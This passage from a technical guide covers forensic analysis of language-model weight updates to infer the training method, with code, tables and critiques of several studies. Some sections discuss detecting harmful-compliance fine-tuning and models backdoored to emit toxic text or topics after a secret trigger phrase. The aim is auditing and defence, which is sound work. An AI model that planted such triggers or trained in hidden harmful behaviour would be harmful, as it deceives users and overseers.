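print("by chance:", m1.sum().item() * m2.sum().item() / a.numel())
print("from weight size:", expected)
```

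If the number of shared changes is close to the last figure, the overlap is evidence of little more than a common parent. If it is much higher, the next step is to check how often the shared changes have the same sign. Replacing `m2` with a mask of the principal weights makes the code run the fairer test of whether training avoids those weights.

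## Comparing an unknown update with updates of known origin

The sparsity, spectrum and location of an update depend on the parent model and the learning rate as well as the training method. A better test is to train several models from the same parent by known methods and see which of their updates the unknown one most resembles. These reference runs must share the parent because, as Zhu and colleagues found, reinforcement learning runs with different data and algorithms still change the same regions of a given model.

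The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between two updates. It ignores their size, so a short run can match a long one. Alternatively, one can compute many features of each update and train a classifier on the reference runs to learn which features separate the methods. A classifier can pick up subtler differences, but it needs more runs and can easily learn differences unrelated to the method.

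### Six losses on the same answers

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, tested how much the loss alone affects an update's direction. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each mathematics problem, and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. The researchers then trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 on the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all with the same random starting values, using six losses:

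- **SFT** trains on every answer, right or wrong.
- **RFT** trains on the right answers only. They come from the teacher, so this isn't the on-policy RFT described earlier.
- **RIFT** keeps all the answers but weights them by reward.
- **DFT** multiplies the SFT loss for each token by the model's current probability for that token.
- **Offline GRPO** weights each of the teacher's answers by how it compares with the others in its group.
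- **DPO** trains on pairs of right and wrong answers.

They also trained adapters with ordinary (online) GRPO and DAPO. The table compares each method with SFT.

| Method | Cosine with SFT | Agreement of leading output direction | Smallest angle between leading subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.977 | 0.97–0.98 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | 0.967 | 0.97–0.98 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 18.5° |
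| DFT | 0.572 | 0.64–0.67 | 26.7° |
| DPO | about 0.06 | 0.11 | 54.6° |
| Online GRPO | 0.025 | not reported | not reported |

Nikolich and colleagues say in their ICML 2026 abstract that SFT, RFT and RIFT have cosines of at least 0.97. The three values in the paper's text are 0.977, 0.967 and 0.969, so two of them reach 0.97 only after rounding. When the paper compares all eight methods using adapters trained in one consistent setup, the cosines range from 0.94 to 0.98. AlexWortega, in *Capability Vectors*, gives the same range for the 28 adapters released with the study. The safer lower bound is therefore 0.94, though the choice hardly affects the conclusion, since cosines of 0.97 and 0.94 correspond to angles of 14° and 20°.

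### Why the offline methods agree

SFT and RFT may agree so closely because they trained on nearly the same text. The dataset had about 75,000 answers, four for each of about 19,000 problems, but only about 1,800 pairs for DPO. If every problem with both right and wrong answers supplied at least one pair, no more than a tenth of the problems had both. Unless the teacher got all four answers wrong on many problems, removing the wrong answers for RFT changed the dataset very little. With a weaker teacher, SFT and RFT could differ much more.

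Offline GRPO's similarity to SFT follows partly from its definition. The weight on answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \bar{r} + 0.1,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. If three of four answers are right, each right answer gets +0.35 and the wrong one gets −0.65. If all four are right, each gets +0.1, which is just SFT with a tenth of the weight. The same is true if all four are wrong. The constant 0.1 adds a tenth of the SFT loss to every group, and only groups with mixed results contribute anything else.

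Nikolich and colleagues report that 67% of the offline GRPO update is orthogonal to the SFT update. This figure is the length of the orthogonal component divided by the length of the whole GRPO update, and it follows from the cosine of 0.74 between the two updates ($\sqrt{1 - 0.74^2} \approx 0.67$). By squared length, 55% of the GRPO update lies along the SFT direction and 45% is orthogonal to it. The length ratio rises with depth, from about 0.55 in the middle layers to 0.79–0.86 in the last five.

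DFT needs no reward and differs from SFT by a single factor, yet it moves further from SFT than offline GRPO does. If the model gives the next token in an answer a probability $p$, SFT pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$, and DFT with a strength of $p(1-p)$. These strengths are 0.99 and about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and 0.10 and 0.09 for a token with a probability of 0.9. DFT therefore nearly eliminates the influence of unlikely tokens, which dominate SFT. (The paper says that DFT down-weights confident tokens, but its formula does the opposite.) DFT changes the balance of tokens within every answer, whereas RFT only removes some answers.

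An update whose cosine with an SFT update is 0.57 could come from a variant of SFT, so this cosine doesn't measure how close a method is to reinforcement learning.

### What a near-zero cosine means

Two SFT updates can have a cosine almost as low as that between SFT and DPO updates, so a cosine near zero with SFT is not a clear sign of a different method. DPO and online GRPO both have cosines close to zero with SFT. When Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and 0.36 at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

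The cause is LoRA's random initialization. In the product $BA$, written in the same order as in the GeoRA formula, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. At a low learning rate, $A$ hardly moves, so the update can respond only to the 32 input directions that $A$ started with. A different seed gives a different 32. Most of the attention matrices in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 input dimensions, so if $A$ didn't move at all, two runs that differed only in their seed would have an expected cosine of roughly $32/2560 \approx 0.01$.

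$B$ has no such restriction, and it determines what the update writes to the output. In the two SFT runs, the leading output directions agreed at 0.99, while the leading input directions agreed at only 0.07. Averaging the two updates gave a model with almost the same loss as either run, so the updates were probably different versions of one solution.

The high cosines among SFT, RFT and RIFT thus depend partly on their shared seed. Someone examining another developer's adapter won't know its seed, so a raw cosine near zero is almost no evidence about the loss used to train it. Output directions are a better basis for comparison. Their agreement is 0.99 between two seeds of SFT and 0.11 between DPO and SFT, so DPO still looks different from SFT.

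The DPO and SFT updates do share part of an output direction, though. The smallest of the ten angles between their leading output subspaces is 54.6°, while for two random subspaces it would be around 80°. Nikolich and colleagues describe the updates as orthogonal in essentially every direction, but they base this on the largest angle, which is close to 90°.

The learning rate may explain part of the remaining difference between DPO and SFT. DPO's rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate for the other offline losses, because higher rates made training diverge. Two SFT runs with a tenfold difference in learning rate produced updates with a cosine of about 0.55 and sizes that differed by a factor of only about three. The learning rate therefore affects both direction and size, but if DPO responds similarly, it can't account for a fall in cosine to 0.06.

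DPO and SFT also used different data. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps would have taken DPO through its 1,800 pairs about 18 times, but SFT through less than half of its answers. Nikolich and colleagues leave a comparison at equal learning rates for later work, but the released adapters already include SFT at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with the same seed as DPO. Measuring the cosine between these two adapters would remove the difference in learning rate and leave only the differences in loss and data.

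The original model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT and similar losses reduced this to 87–88%, while DPO scored 93.5%, the highest of the six. DPO's update was about a thirteenth the size of SFT's, so DPO may have scored best because it changed the model so little.

The study also reports a loss barrier between RIFT and DPO, meaning that a mixture of the two models does worse than either. The reported losses along the path from RIFT to DPO are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, and the last is DPO's own loss. The loss rises steadily to that endpoint instead of peaking between the two models, so these numbers don't support using a loss barrier as a test for DPO.

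Online GRPO differs from the offline methods mainly in the source of its answers. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling, rather than the group-relative loss, moved its update away from SFT. That is plausible, but their offline version has the extra SFT term described above, which pulls it towards SFT. They also report online GRPO's learning rate as $10^{-6}$ in one place and as the same as SFT's in another. Running SFT on the student's own correct answers would be a better test, because only the source of the answers would change.

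Online GRPO and online DAPO updates had a cosine similarity of −0.16, although DAPO is a variant of GRPO and both runs used the same parent and seed. These runs therefore don't share a single "reinforcement learning direction" that an unknown update could match. A low similarity to SFT rules out some forms of SFT on similar data, but it doesn't identify what the developer did instead. To identify DPO or GRPO, an investigator would first have to show that separate runs of that method resemble one another. The paper's seed results cover only SFT. The released files include online GRPO and DAPO at two seeds and three learning rates, so an investigator could check this for both methods, but not for DPO, which has only one adapter.

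### A classifier with very few test cases

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, fitted classifiers to 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | SFT on preferred responses, with various seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO in favour of the more harmful response |
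| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO in favour of the less helpful response |
| Steering | 10 | a calculation from the model's activations, with no training |
| Earlier experiment | 4 | DPO with mixed settings |

For each adapted matrix, Paul computed the size of the update, measures of its rank, and the cosines between its leading output directions and those of the average healthy adapter. A logistic regression combined these features into a score, using a fitted weight for each. Paul reports an AUC of 1.00 for every pair of groups tested. The AUC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

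The test groups had only two to five adapters each. The comparison of the two DPO groups used five test adapters, presumably three and two, which random scores would separate perfectly one time in ten. Using only query projections gave an AUC of 0.50, and using only value projections gave 0.83. Paul infers that query weights show only that something changed, while value weights show what changed. But if the split was three and two, there are only six pairs to rank, so the AUCs correspond to three and five correctly ranked pairs, and the inference depends on a difference of two pairs.

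The test adapters were also closely related to the training adapters. Within each DPO group, the adapters shared a seed, settings and 200 training examples, and differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000. A random split can put the 300-step and 1,000-step versions in the training set and the 600-step version in the test set. The classifier then only has to match the test adapter to adapters from nearly the same run.

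Paul's SFT and DPO groups differ in much more than the loss. The SFT adapters learned from good responses and the DPO adapters learned to favour bad ones, so the classifier may have separated good targets from bad ones. The seed also varied across the SFT adapters but was fixed for DPO. To isolate the effect of the loss, the experiment would also need DPO with ordinary preferences and SFT on the bad responses. The two DPO groups are a cleaner comparison because they share a loss and settings, but separating them identifies the data, not the method.

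When Paul applied the classifier for DPO and healthy adapters to the steering adapters, the AUC was 0.00, because every steering adapter had a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that such a monitor would classify steering adapters as safe. But the AUC, as described, compares steering adapters only with DPO adapters, so steering adapters could still score higher than healthy ones. The steering adapters also produced incoherent text at every strength tested, so they aren't a realistic example of another training method. The result is still a useful warning that a classifier will produce a score even for an adapter unlike any in its training data, and that score may be meaningless.

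### TRACE and its reference banks

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a more careful reference method that detects whether SFT trained a model to comply with harmful requests. TRACE doesn't distinguish SFT from DPO or reinforcement learning, but the same design could be used with reference runs for different methods.

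For each parent model, Bao and colleagues trained separate banks of reference adapters on harmful compliance, refusals and ordinary useful tasks. They averaged the updates in each bank, then combined the refusal and useful-task averages into one harmless reference. This gives two reference updates, $\mu_C$ for harmful compliance and $\mu_N$ for harmless training. TRACE finds the nonnegative amounts of each that best fit the unknown update,

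$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N,$$

and the score is the harmful share, $\gamma_C/(\gamma_C + \gamma_N)$. If the references are perpendicular and of unit size, and the unknown update has components of 0.2 and 0.6 along them, the score is 0.25. Doubling the update doesn't change the score.

An update with components of 0.002 and 0.006, and a component of 1 in an unrelated direction, would also score 0.25. The score should therefore come with a measure of how much of the update the references explain. Bao and colleagues' experiment on models trained to produce toxic text after a secret trigger phrase shows why. The original method had an AUC of 0.232, worse than guessing. Adding 24 backdoored references for each parent raised it to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen.

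In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four parent models with 7–8 billion weights each, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. TRACE ranked the models from each parent almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.986–0.992. The researchers then trained matched pairs with the same prompts, example order, seed and settings, in which one model learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.988. Paul's comparison of SFT and DPO lacked this kind of control.

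They also tested an adaptation of Paul's spectral features on the same task. Its AUC was 0.63–0.68 across four settings, slightly worse than that of update size alone (0.64–0.74). Paul's perfect score therefore probably doesn't carry over to a larger and more varied set of adapters.

TRACE came close to its results with 16 references per objective when it used only four for Llama and Mistral, or eight for Qwen and OLMo. Even one reference gave rank correlations of 0.919–0.959, but individual scores then varied much more with the choice of reference. Averaging over references probably helps because each LoRA seed covers different input directions.

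A reference bank is meant only for the parent it was made for, so investigators have to train new references for each parent. Within a parent, the ranking held across changes in learning rate, run length, LoRA rank and dataset. It also held across a switch from LoRA references to fully fine-tuned models, with rank correlations of 0.916–0.991. This is surprising, because the harmful-versus-harmless directions from LoRA and full fine-tuning had cosines of only 0.003–0.006 in three of the parents. A component this small can still rank models correctly if it grows steadily with the share of harmful examples, but small systematic errors could easily outweigh it. The cosine for OLMo was 0.951, so far from the others that it is worth checking whether any LoRA checkpoints ended up in the full fine-tuning group.

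### What else the weights reveal

An unknown update also contains information about the training data, and some methods recover this information better than any method has yet recovered the loss. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a fine-tuning dataset. It creates 15 intermediate models by interpolating between the parent and the fine-tuned model. At each one, it measures how strongly examples from each category would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. A small neural network, trained on runs with known mixtures, converts these measurements into proportions.

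Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, treating the classes in four text datasets as the categories. The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal proportions. A simpler method, which checks how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on each example, had errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points. WARP's errors were therefore 27% and 26% lower than the simpler method's, smaller reductions than the 35% and 30% reported in the paper. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP's best result for GPT-2 was an error of 6.3 points, hardly better than the 6.9 from assuming equal proportions.

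WARP also needs labelled examples from the same source as the training data. It can estimate how much of each category a developer used, but only for categories the investigator thought to include.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tests whether weights reveal the general subject of the training data. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text, and fiction or poetry. For each dataset, Rane tested a classifier that had seen only adapters trained on the other datasets, so it had to recognize a medical adapter, for example, using what it had learned from other medical datasets.

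Statistics of the weight differences identified the domain 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Because the two adapters for each dataset aren't independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%, which includes chance. The model's internal activations identified the domain 61% of the time and its generated text 64%, even though the prompts were neutral, such as "Describe your morning routine," so an investigator who can run the model should do so. However, Rane's weight features left out the directions of the update, which were the most useful features in Paul's classifier, so 42% isn't a limit on what weights can reveal.

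A classifier using the same weight features identified the exact dataset 100% of the time when its training data included another adapter trained on that dataset, even if the new adapter used a different sample of it. Recognizing a known recipe is thus much easier than recognizing a new example of the same category. A classifier for training methods could likewise have perfect accuracy on familiar GRPO recipes but poor accuracy on a GRPO run from another team.

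Changing the LoRA rank caused another failure. Rane trained the weight classifier on rank-16 adapters and tested it on ten adapters of rank 8 or 64. It classified three correctly and labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. The size and spectrum of an update change with its rank, and the classifier could not learn to ignore those changes because all its training adapters had the same rank.

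In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own updates. They made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each teaching a model to talk about a particular topic, but only after a secret code. They then trained a separate adapter on 4,660 of these updates, applying it together with one update at a time and teaching the combined model to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

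On the 100 remaining updates, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When another model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter also worked with secret triggers that weren't in its training data. Goel and colleagues trained it only on rank-1 updates, but it also worked on updates of higher rank. On full-parameter updates, it worked well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

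The same approach might work for the question "How were you trained?", but the training set would have to include thousands of updates with known methods. Producing that many is practical for tiny SFT runs but much less so for reinforcement learning. The adapter would probably also learn whatever else distinguished the methods in that set, such as the size of the update or the subject of the data.

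### Setting up a comparison

The code below compares two updates to the same matrix. The output overlap is the same kind of score as the SVD overlap in Witness Overlap, but for output directions. It is about `chance` if the updates are unrelated.

```python
k = 8
p = parent[name].float()
d1 = unknown[name].float() - p
d2 = reference[name].float() - p

cosine = (d1 * d2).sum() / (d1.norm() * d2.norm())

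U1 = torch.linalg.svd(d1, full_matrices=False)[0][:, :k]
U2 = torch.linalg.svd(d2, full_matrices=False)[0][:, :k]
overlap = (U1.T @ U2).norm()**2 / k
chance = k / d1.shape[0]
```

1. **Use the real parent and the same kind of training.** If the spectrum of the unknown update shows that the developer used LoRA, train LoRA references of about the same rank. Otherwise, train all the weights. Save the references in the same number format as the unknown model, so that rounding affects them equally.
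2. **Vary the loss and the data separately.** Include SFT on another model's answers and SFT on the parent's own correct answers, as well as GRPO. Run DPO on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. If each method has its own dataset, the comparison can't show which of the two it detected.
3. **Use several seeds and learning rates for every method.** Four to eight references per group were enough for TRACE. Try at least three learning rates, and let the ranges for different methods overlap.
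4. **Compare the references with one another first.** Two runs of the same method with different seeds should be more alike than runs of different methods. If they aren't, the measure can't identify the method for this parent, however close the unknown update is to one of the references.
5. **Hold out whole recipes.** A recipe here means a dataset, learning rate and run length. All adapters from one recipe should go into either the training set or the test set. Use at least five test recipes per method: random scores would separate five from five perfectly only once in 252 attempts.
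6. **Leave out one method completely.** Train the classifier without DPO, for instance, then give it DPO updates. If it confidently calls them SFT or GRPO, it needs a minimum similarity below which it returns no answer.

If the unknown model may have gone through two training stages, some of the reference runs need two stages as well, because single-stage runs alone include nothing that resembles SFT followed by GRPO.

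Five methods, each with four seeds and three learning rates, require 60 runs for one parent, and the reinforcement learning runs would take by far the most compute. Short reference runs might be enough. Each TRACE reference used only 64 examples and 100 steps, but the same banks ranked Llama and Qwen models trained on 10,000 examples with correlations of 0.979 and 0.992. All of these runs used SFT, so anyone using short GRPO references should first check that they resemble a few long ones.

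## Weighing the evidence for one training method against another

The measurements so far are most useful for comparing two specific explanations of an update, and how much they help depends on the pair. For example, finding that 75% of the weights are unchanged is fairly good evidence for RLVR over SFT on another model's answers, but almost no evidence for RLVR over RFT.

| Competing explanations | Measurement that separates them | Main limitation |
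|---|---|---|
| Off-policy SFT or RLVR | Share of unchanged weights, then $\kappa$ | SFT at a low learning rate or in pure bf16 can look like RLVR |
| SFT on a reasoning model's answers (distillation) or RLVR | Share of unchanged weights, then $\kappa$ | Low learning rates and pure bf16 cause the same confusion |
| On-policy distillation or RLVR | Share of unchanged weights, among models from one parent | 51.6% and 77.2% on Qwen3-8B, but both are ordinary values for RLVR on other parents |
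| RFT or RLVR | None | Both can leave most weights unchanged |
| DPO or RLVR | Leverage (explained below), in some cases | A high value favours DPO, but some DPO updates have the same values as RLVR |
| GRPO or DAPO | None | 79.9% and 79.7% unchanged from one parent |

DAPO is GRPO with a few changes to the loss and prompt selection, so it isn't surprising that the two leave the same traces in the weights, even in runs by different teams.

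### A likelihood ratio from public models

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a measured result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the measurement by this ratio gives the odds after it. The starting odds come from outside the weights, for example from the model card or the developer's usual methods.

Take the result "more than 25% of the weights are unchanged under an exact match". In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, all 12 RLVR stages are above that cut and all three SFT stages are below it. Using those proportions directly would give an infinite ratio, which is absurd after only three SFT models. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case to each outcome. RLVR then has 13 of 14 cases above the cut, and SFT has 1 of 5:

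$$\frac{13/14}{1/5} \approx 4.6.$$

If the two methods seemed equally likely beforehand, a result above the cut raises the probability of RLVR to 82%. A result below the cut favours SFT by a likelihood ratio of $(4/5)/(1/14) \approx 11$.

The ratio of 4.6 is low mainly because there are only three SFT models. With so few, even a thousand RLVR models above the cut couldn't raise it past 5. *What a Weight Update Buys* adds two SFT stages of Olmo 3, each with 1% unchanged, and nine reinforcement learning stages with 53–79% unchanged. Including them raises the ratio to 6.7.

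The same paper has SFT runs that break the rule. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B in pure bf16 left 99%, 90% and 36% of the weights unchanged at learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$. All three are above the cut, and the last used an ordinary learning rate for SFT. Counting these closely related runs as a single exception lowers the ratio from 6.7 to 3.8.

All these ratios make the test look stronger than it is, because models with the same parent aren't independent. The 12 RLVR stages in the first survey have only seven parents, and five of the stages started from the same distilled model. Counting each parent once lowers the ratio to 4.4. The drop is small because the ratio depends more on the three SFT models. A bigger concern is that the 25% cut was chosen after looking at the data, which have a gap between 18.8% and 36.3%. Every model in that survey also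 descends from Qwen, so the ratio could be quite different for a Llama or Mistral model.

### The same calculation with RFT

Now suppose the alternative to RLVR is RFT. Both RFT cases that Mukherjee and colleagues measured are well above the cut, at 91.2% and 69.4%. They used the looser $10^{-5}$ tolerance, but even a fall of 30 points under an exact match would leave both above 25%. With the imaginary cases added, RFT has 3 of 4 above the cut, and the ratio is

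$$\frac{13/14}{3/4} \approx 1.2.$$

From even odds, the probability of RLVR rises only to 55%. The real cases alone give a ratio of exactly 1, so the increase comes entirely from the imaginary cases, which affect a sample of two more than a sample of 12.

The unchanged share, the spectral shift, the principal angles and the avoidance of principal weights all depend heavily on the size of the update, so together they may amount to little more than one test. Multiplying their ratios to make up for a weak test could therefore overstate the evidence. If each ratio were 4.6, the product would be about 450. $\kappa$ is more independent because it divides out the size, although its high values for SFT come from only two models.

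### DPO, SimPO and agent models

Zhu and colleagues also examined eight models outside mathematics and code. Six were agents trained with GRPO or its variants to search the web, fix software, plan, shop online or do simulated household tasks. The other two were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and SimPO. In all these groups, the spectra stayed stable and the updates avoided the principal weights, as in the mathematics and code models.

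They take this as evidence that a common bias operates throughout reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and SimPO. It also means these traces can't distinguish preference optimization from RLVR, or show whether the model learned mathematics or web search.

The preference result has a narrow basis because both models have the same parent. The SimPO paper reports that this parent also generated the responses for both models, and that a separate model ranked them. The comparison therefore changes the loss while keeping the data fairly close to on-policy. It doesn't show what DPO does when the responses come from another model.

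The share of unchanged weights is no better at distinguishing RLVR from DPO. *What a Weight Update Buys* reports exact counts for five DPO stages, each compared with its own SFT parent. The unchanged share ranges from 26% to 79%, so all five stages are above the 25% cutoff, and the ratio of RLVR to DPO is about 1.1.

The 26% figure, which comes from an exact match, is for Zephyr-7B-beta. Mukherjee and colleagues found only 7% of weights unchanged using a tolerance, which can't find fewer unchanged weights than an exact match does in the same two files. Their comparison therefore almost certainly included Zephyr's SFT stage, so their main example of a dense DPO update isn't one, although 26% is still the lowest of the five.

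The size of the update doesn't distinguish the methods either. The DPO stages changed the weights by 0.04–0.14% of their overall size, and the reinforcement learning stages by 0.05–0.15%. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) includes a control DPO run in which the preferred and rejected responses were swapped in a random half of the pairs. That model learned no consistent preference, and its accuracy on new pairs was 51%, compared with 65% and 74% for two normal runs. Yet all three updates had the same overall size to three digits.

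The direction of the weight changes relative to the model's activations may also help identify the training method. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, trained three copies of one Pythia-410M checkpoint with the same optimizer, batch size and number of steps. One copy continued ordinary text training, one had SFT and one had DPO. For the query and key matrices, they measured how much of the change lay in the 50 main directions of the matrices' inputs, relative to a random update. This measure was 3.52 for SFT, 3.74 for DPO and 6.91 for text training.

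The layer's input shapes each token's gradient and doesn't depend on the loss, which helps explain why SFT and DPO give such similar results. Across 14 public comparisons, the same measure ranged from 1.22 to 3.14, so a difference of 0.2 wouldn't help identify the training method of a model with an unknown recipe. The experiment didn't include a copy trained with RLVR, but if SFT and DPO are this close, there is little reason to expect DPO and RLVR to differ much.

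### Leverage

The most promising way to separate DPO from RLVR without reference runs is a measure that *What a Weight Update Buys* calls leverage. It is the effect of an update on the model's output probabilities, relative to the effect of a random update of the same size. With $F$ as the Fisher matrix from the KL bound and $\Delta$ as the update,

$$L = \frac{\Delta^{\top} F \Delta \,/\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{\text{average of the same quantity over random updates}}.$$

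In the earlier example, the model has two directions with responses of 4 and 0.01, so the average for random updates is about 2. An update entirely in the first direction has a leverage of 2, and one entirely in the second has a leverage of 0.005. Real models have billions of directions, and the outputs are very sensitive to only a few of them, so leverage can reach the thousands. Calculating leverage requires running the parent model on sample text, but no training.

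In all four pipelines with both stages, DPO has the higher leverage:

| Pipeline | Unchanged after DPO | Unchanged after RLVR | DPO leverage | RLVR leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 67% | 61% | 6,165 | 665 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 79% | 68% | 3,304 | 410 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76% | 79% | 22,570 | 621 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 60% | 1,452 | 563 |

Five Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base have leverage between 388 and 1,508. Three of the five DPO stages are above a cut of 2,000 (Zephyr's leverage is only 378), and none of the nine reinforcement learning stages is. After adding the imaginary cases, a value above the cut favours DPO by a ratio of 6.3, and a value below it favours RLVR by a ratio of 2.1.

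The first figure may not hold for other developers' models, because all four pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI and may share a recipe. *What a Weight Update Buys* tested the effect of the recipe by comparing updates of equal size from OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint. The developer's DPO recipe gave a leverage of 1,472–1,508, while a plain DPO recipe gave 237–311, which is below the RLVR stage's 563. Most of the gap came from combining a loss averaged over the length of each response with a batch size of 128. High leverage may therefore indicate that combination more than DPO in general.

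The order also reversed in smaller experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B. As the updates grew from about 0.03% to about 0.1% of the weights' size, DPO's leverage fell from 509 to 171–184, while GRPO's stayed roughly level, going from 300 to 294.

That difference in trend could be useful if a developer publishes checkpoints from within the stage. Leverage stayed between 480 and 620 across 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2's RLVR stage, but fell from about 3,300 to 1,470 during the researchers' repeat of the model's DPO stage. A steep fall would count against RLVR. A flat trend would be less informative, because DPO with a length-averaged loss and otherwise plain settings also produced a flat or rising trend.

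### A dense update

Olmo 3 7B Think's SFT stage is a good test case because its method is public. Suppose an investigator has the checkpoints from before and after this stage but no description of the training. Only 1% of the weights are unchanged. The update is 15% of the weights' overall size, at least 100 times as large as any of the nine reinforcement learning updates.

The survey by Zhu and colleagues doesn't include this model, so its ratio of 11 in favour of SFT over RLVR is fair to use. The large update strengthens the case for SFT somewhat, though it isn't independent evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found much smaller changes after reinforcement learning than after SFT in both models it tested.

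The investigator could reasonably write: "Training moved nearly every weight well beyond the bf16 rounding threshold. SFT on outside responses is much more likely than RLVR alone, but the weight difference could also include a smaller, undetected RLVR or DPO update."

Continued pretraining is still a serious alternative, and measuring leverage on ordinary prose helps test it. Over stretches of 30,000 or more steps, Olmo 3's main pretraining run has a leverage of 0.6–1.5 on prose, about the same as random updates. The SFT update has a leverage of 13 on Wikipedia text. This is evidence against a long stretch of pretraining but not a short one, since 814-step stretches had a leverage of 3.9–15.

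### A sparse update from a known SFT checkpoint

OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage is a harder case. We again treat the method as unknown. The parent is the published SFT checkpoint, 48% of the weights are unchanged, and the leverage is 1,452.

The share of unchanged weights is evidence against ordinary off-policy SFT, by a factor of about 4 to 7. The investigator should first rule out pure bf16 training by plotting the share of changed weights against their original size. The curve should drop sharply to zero if training was in pure bf16, but fall gradually if it used 32-bit master weights.

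Leverage is misleading for this model. When the model is left out of the counts, three of four DPO stages are above the cut of 2,000. Its leverage of 1,452 then favours RLVR over DPO by a factor of 2.7, although the correct answer is DPO. A ratio that small will often favour the wrong method, so the report should leave the choice open: "This stage used small steps or steps that largely cancelled out. Ordinary off-policy SFT is unlikely. The weights don't distinguish between DPO, RLVR and RFT."

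If the developer has described a recipe, the best next step is to repeat it from the same parent. *What a Weight Update Buys* did this for OLMo 2's DPO stage, using the published data and settings but two different data orders:

| | Published model | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of update, relative to the weights | 0.0852% | 0.0859% | 0.0855% |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
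| Unchanged weights | 47.9% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

The match is very close, and each repeat took only 8.6 hours on two H100 processors. This strongly supports the developer's account, particularly since the plain DPO recipe missed the leverage by a factor of about five. The support would be stronger if someone had tried and failed to reach the same three values with RLVR. Without a published recipe and dataset, the investigator has to go back to a broader set of reference runs.

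### A final model with no intermediate checkpoint

With only the base and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, an investigator would see the sum of three updates: SFT at 15% of the weights' size, DPO at 0.04% and RLVR at 0.08%. If the three are at right angles, the DPO and RLVR updates together are only about 0.6% as long as the SFT update, and they lengthen the total difference by about 0.002%. Measurements of the total's size or spectrum are unlikely to detect them.

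Measuring direction has the same problem. For OLMo-2-7B, Ruscio and Thompson found that their query and key measure was 1.71 from the base to the SFT model and 1.70 from the base to the DPO model. It was 2.67 from the SFT parent to the DPO model, but the comparison with the base did not show this change.

One could reasonably conclude that the model went through at least one stage that changed most of its weights, probably SFT. The comparison provides no evidence for or against later preference optimization or RLVR.

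The most useful next step is to look for another model trained from the same unpublished SFT checkpoint, such as a coding version released alongside a mathematics version. Comparing the two final models removes the SFT update they share. If 60% of their stored weights match, each model's last stage probably left at least about 60% of the SFT checkpoint unchanged, since a weight changed by only one of the stages would differ between the models. The true figure could be a few points lower, because both stages may have moved some weights by the same single bf16 step. A match that high would suggest that both final stages were sparse, but it wouldn't show whether they were RLVR, DPO or RFT.

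If there is no such sibling, the investigator needs two-stage reference runs, a case that Bao and colleagues left for later work.

Internal activations can also provide evidence about the training method. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and reinforcement learning models from the same base on the same data, updating all the weights. They then trained a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models using one shared set of features. SFT quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued to develop during training. But each model had only one of the two kinds of training. In a model that had SFT before reinforcement learning, the SFT features could hide the later changes, much as the SFT update does in the weights.
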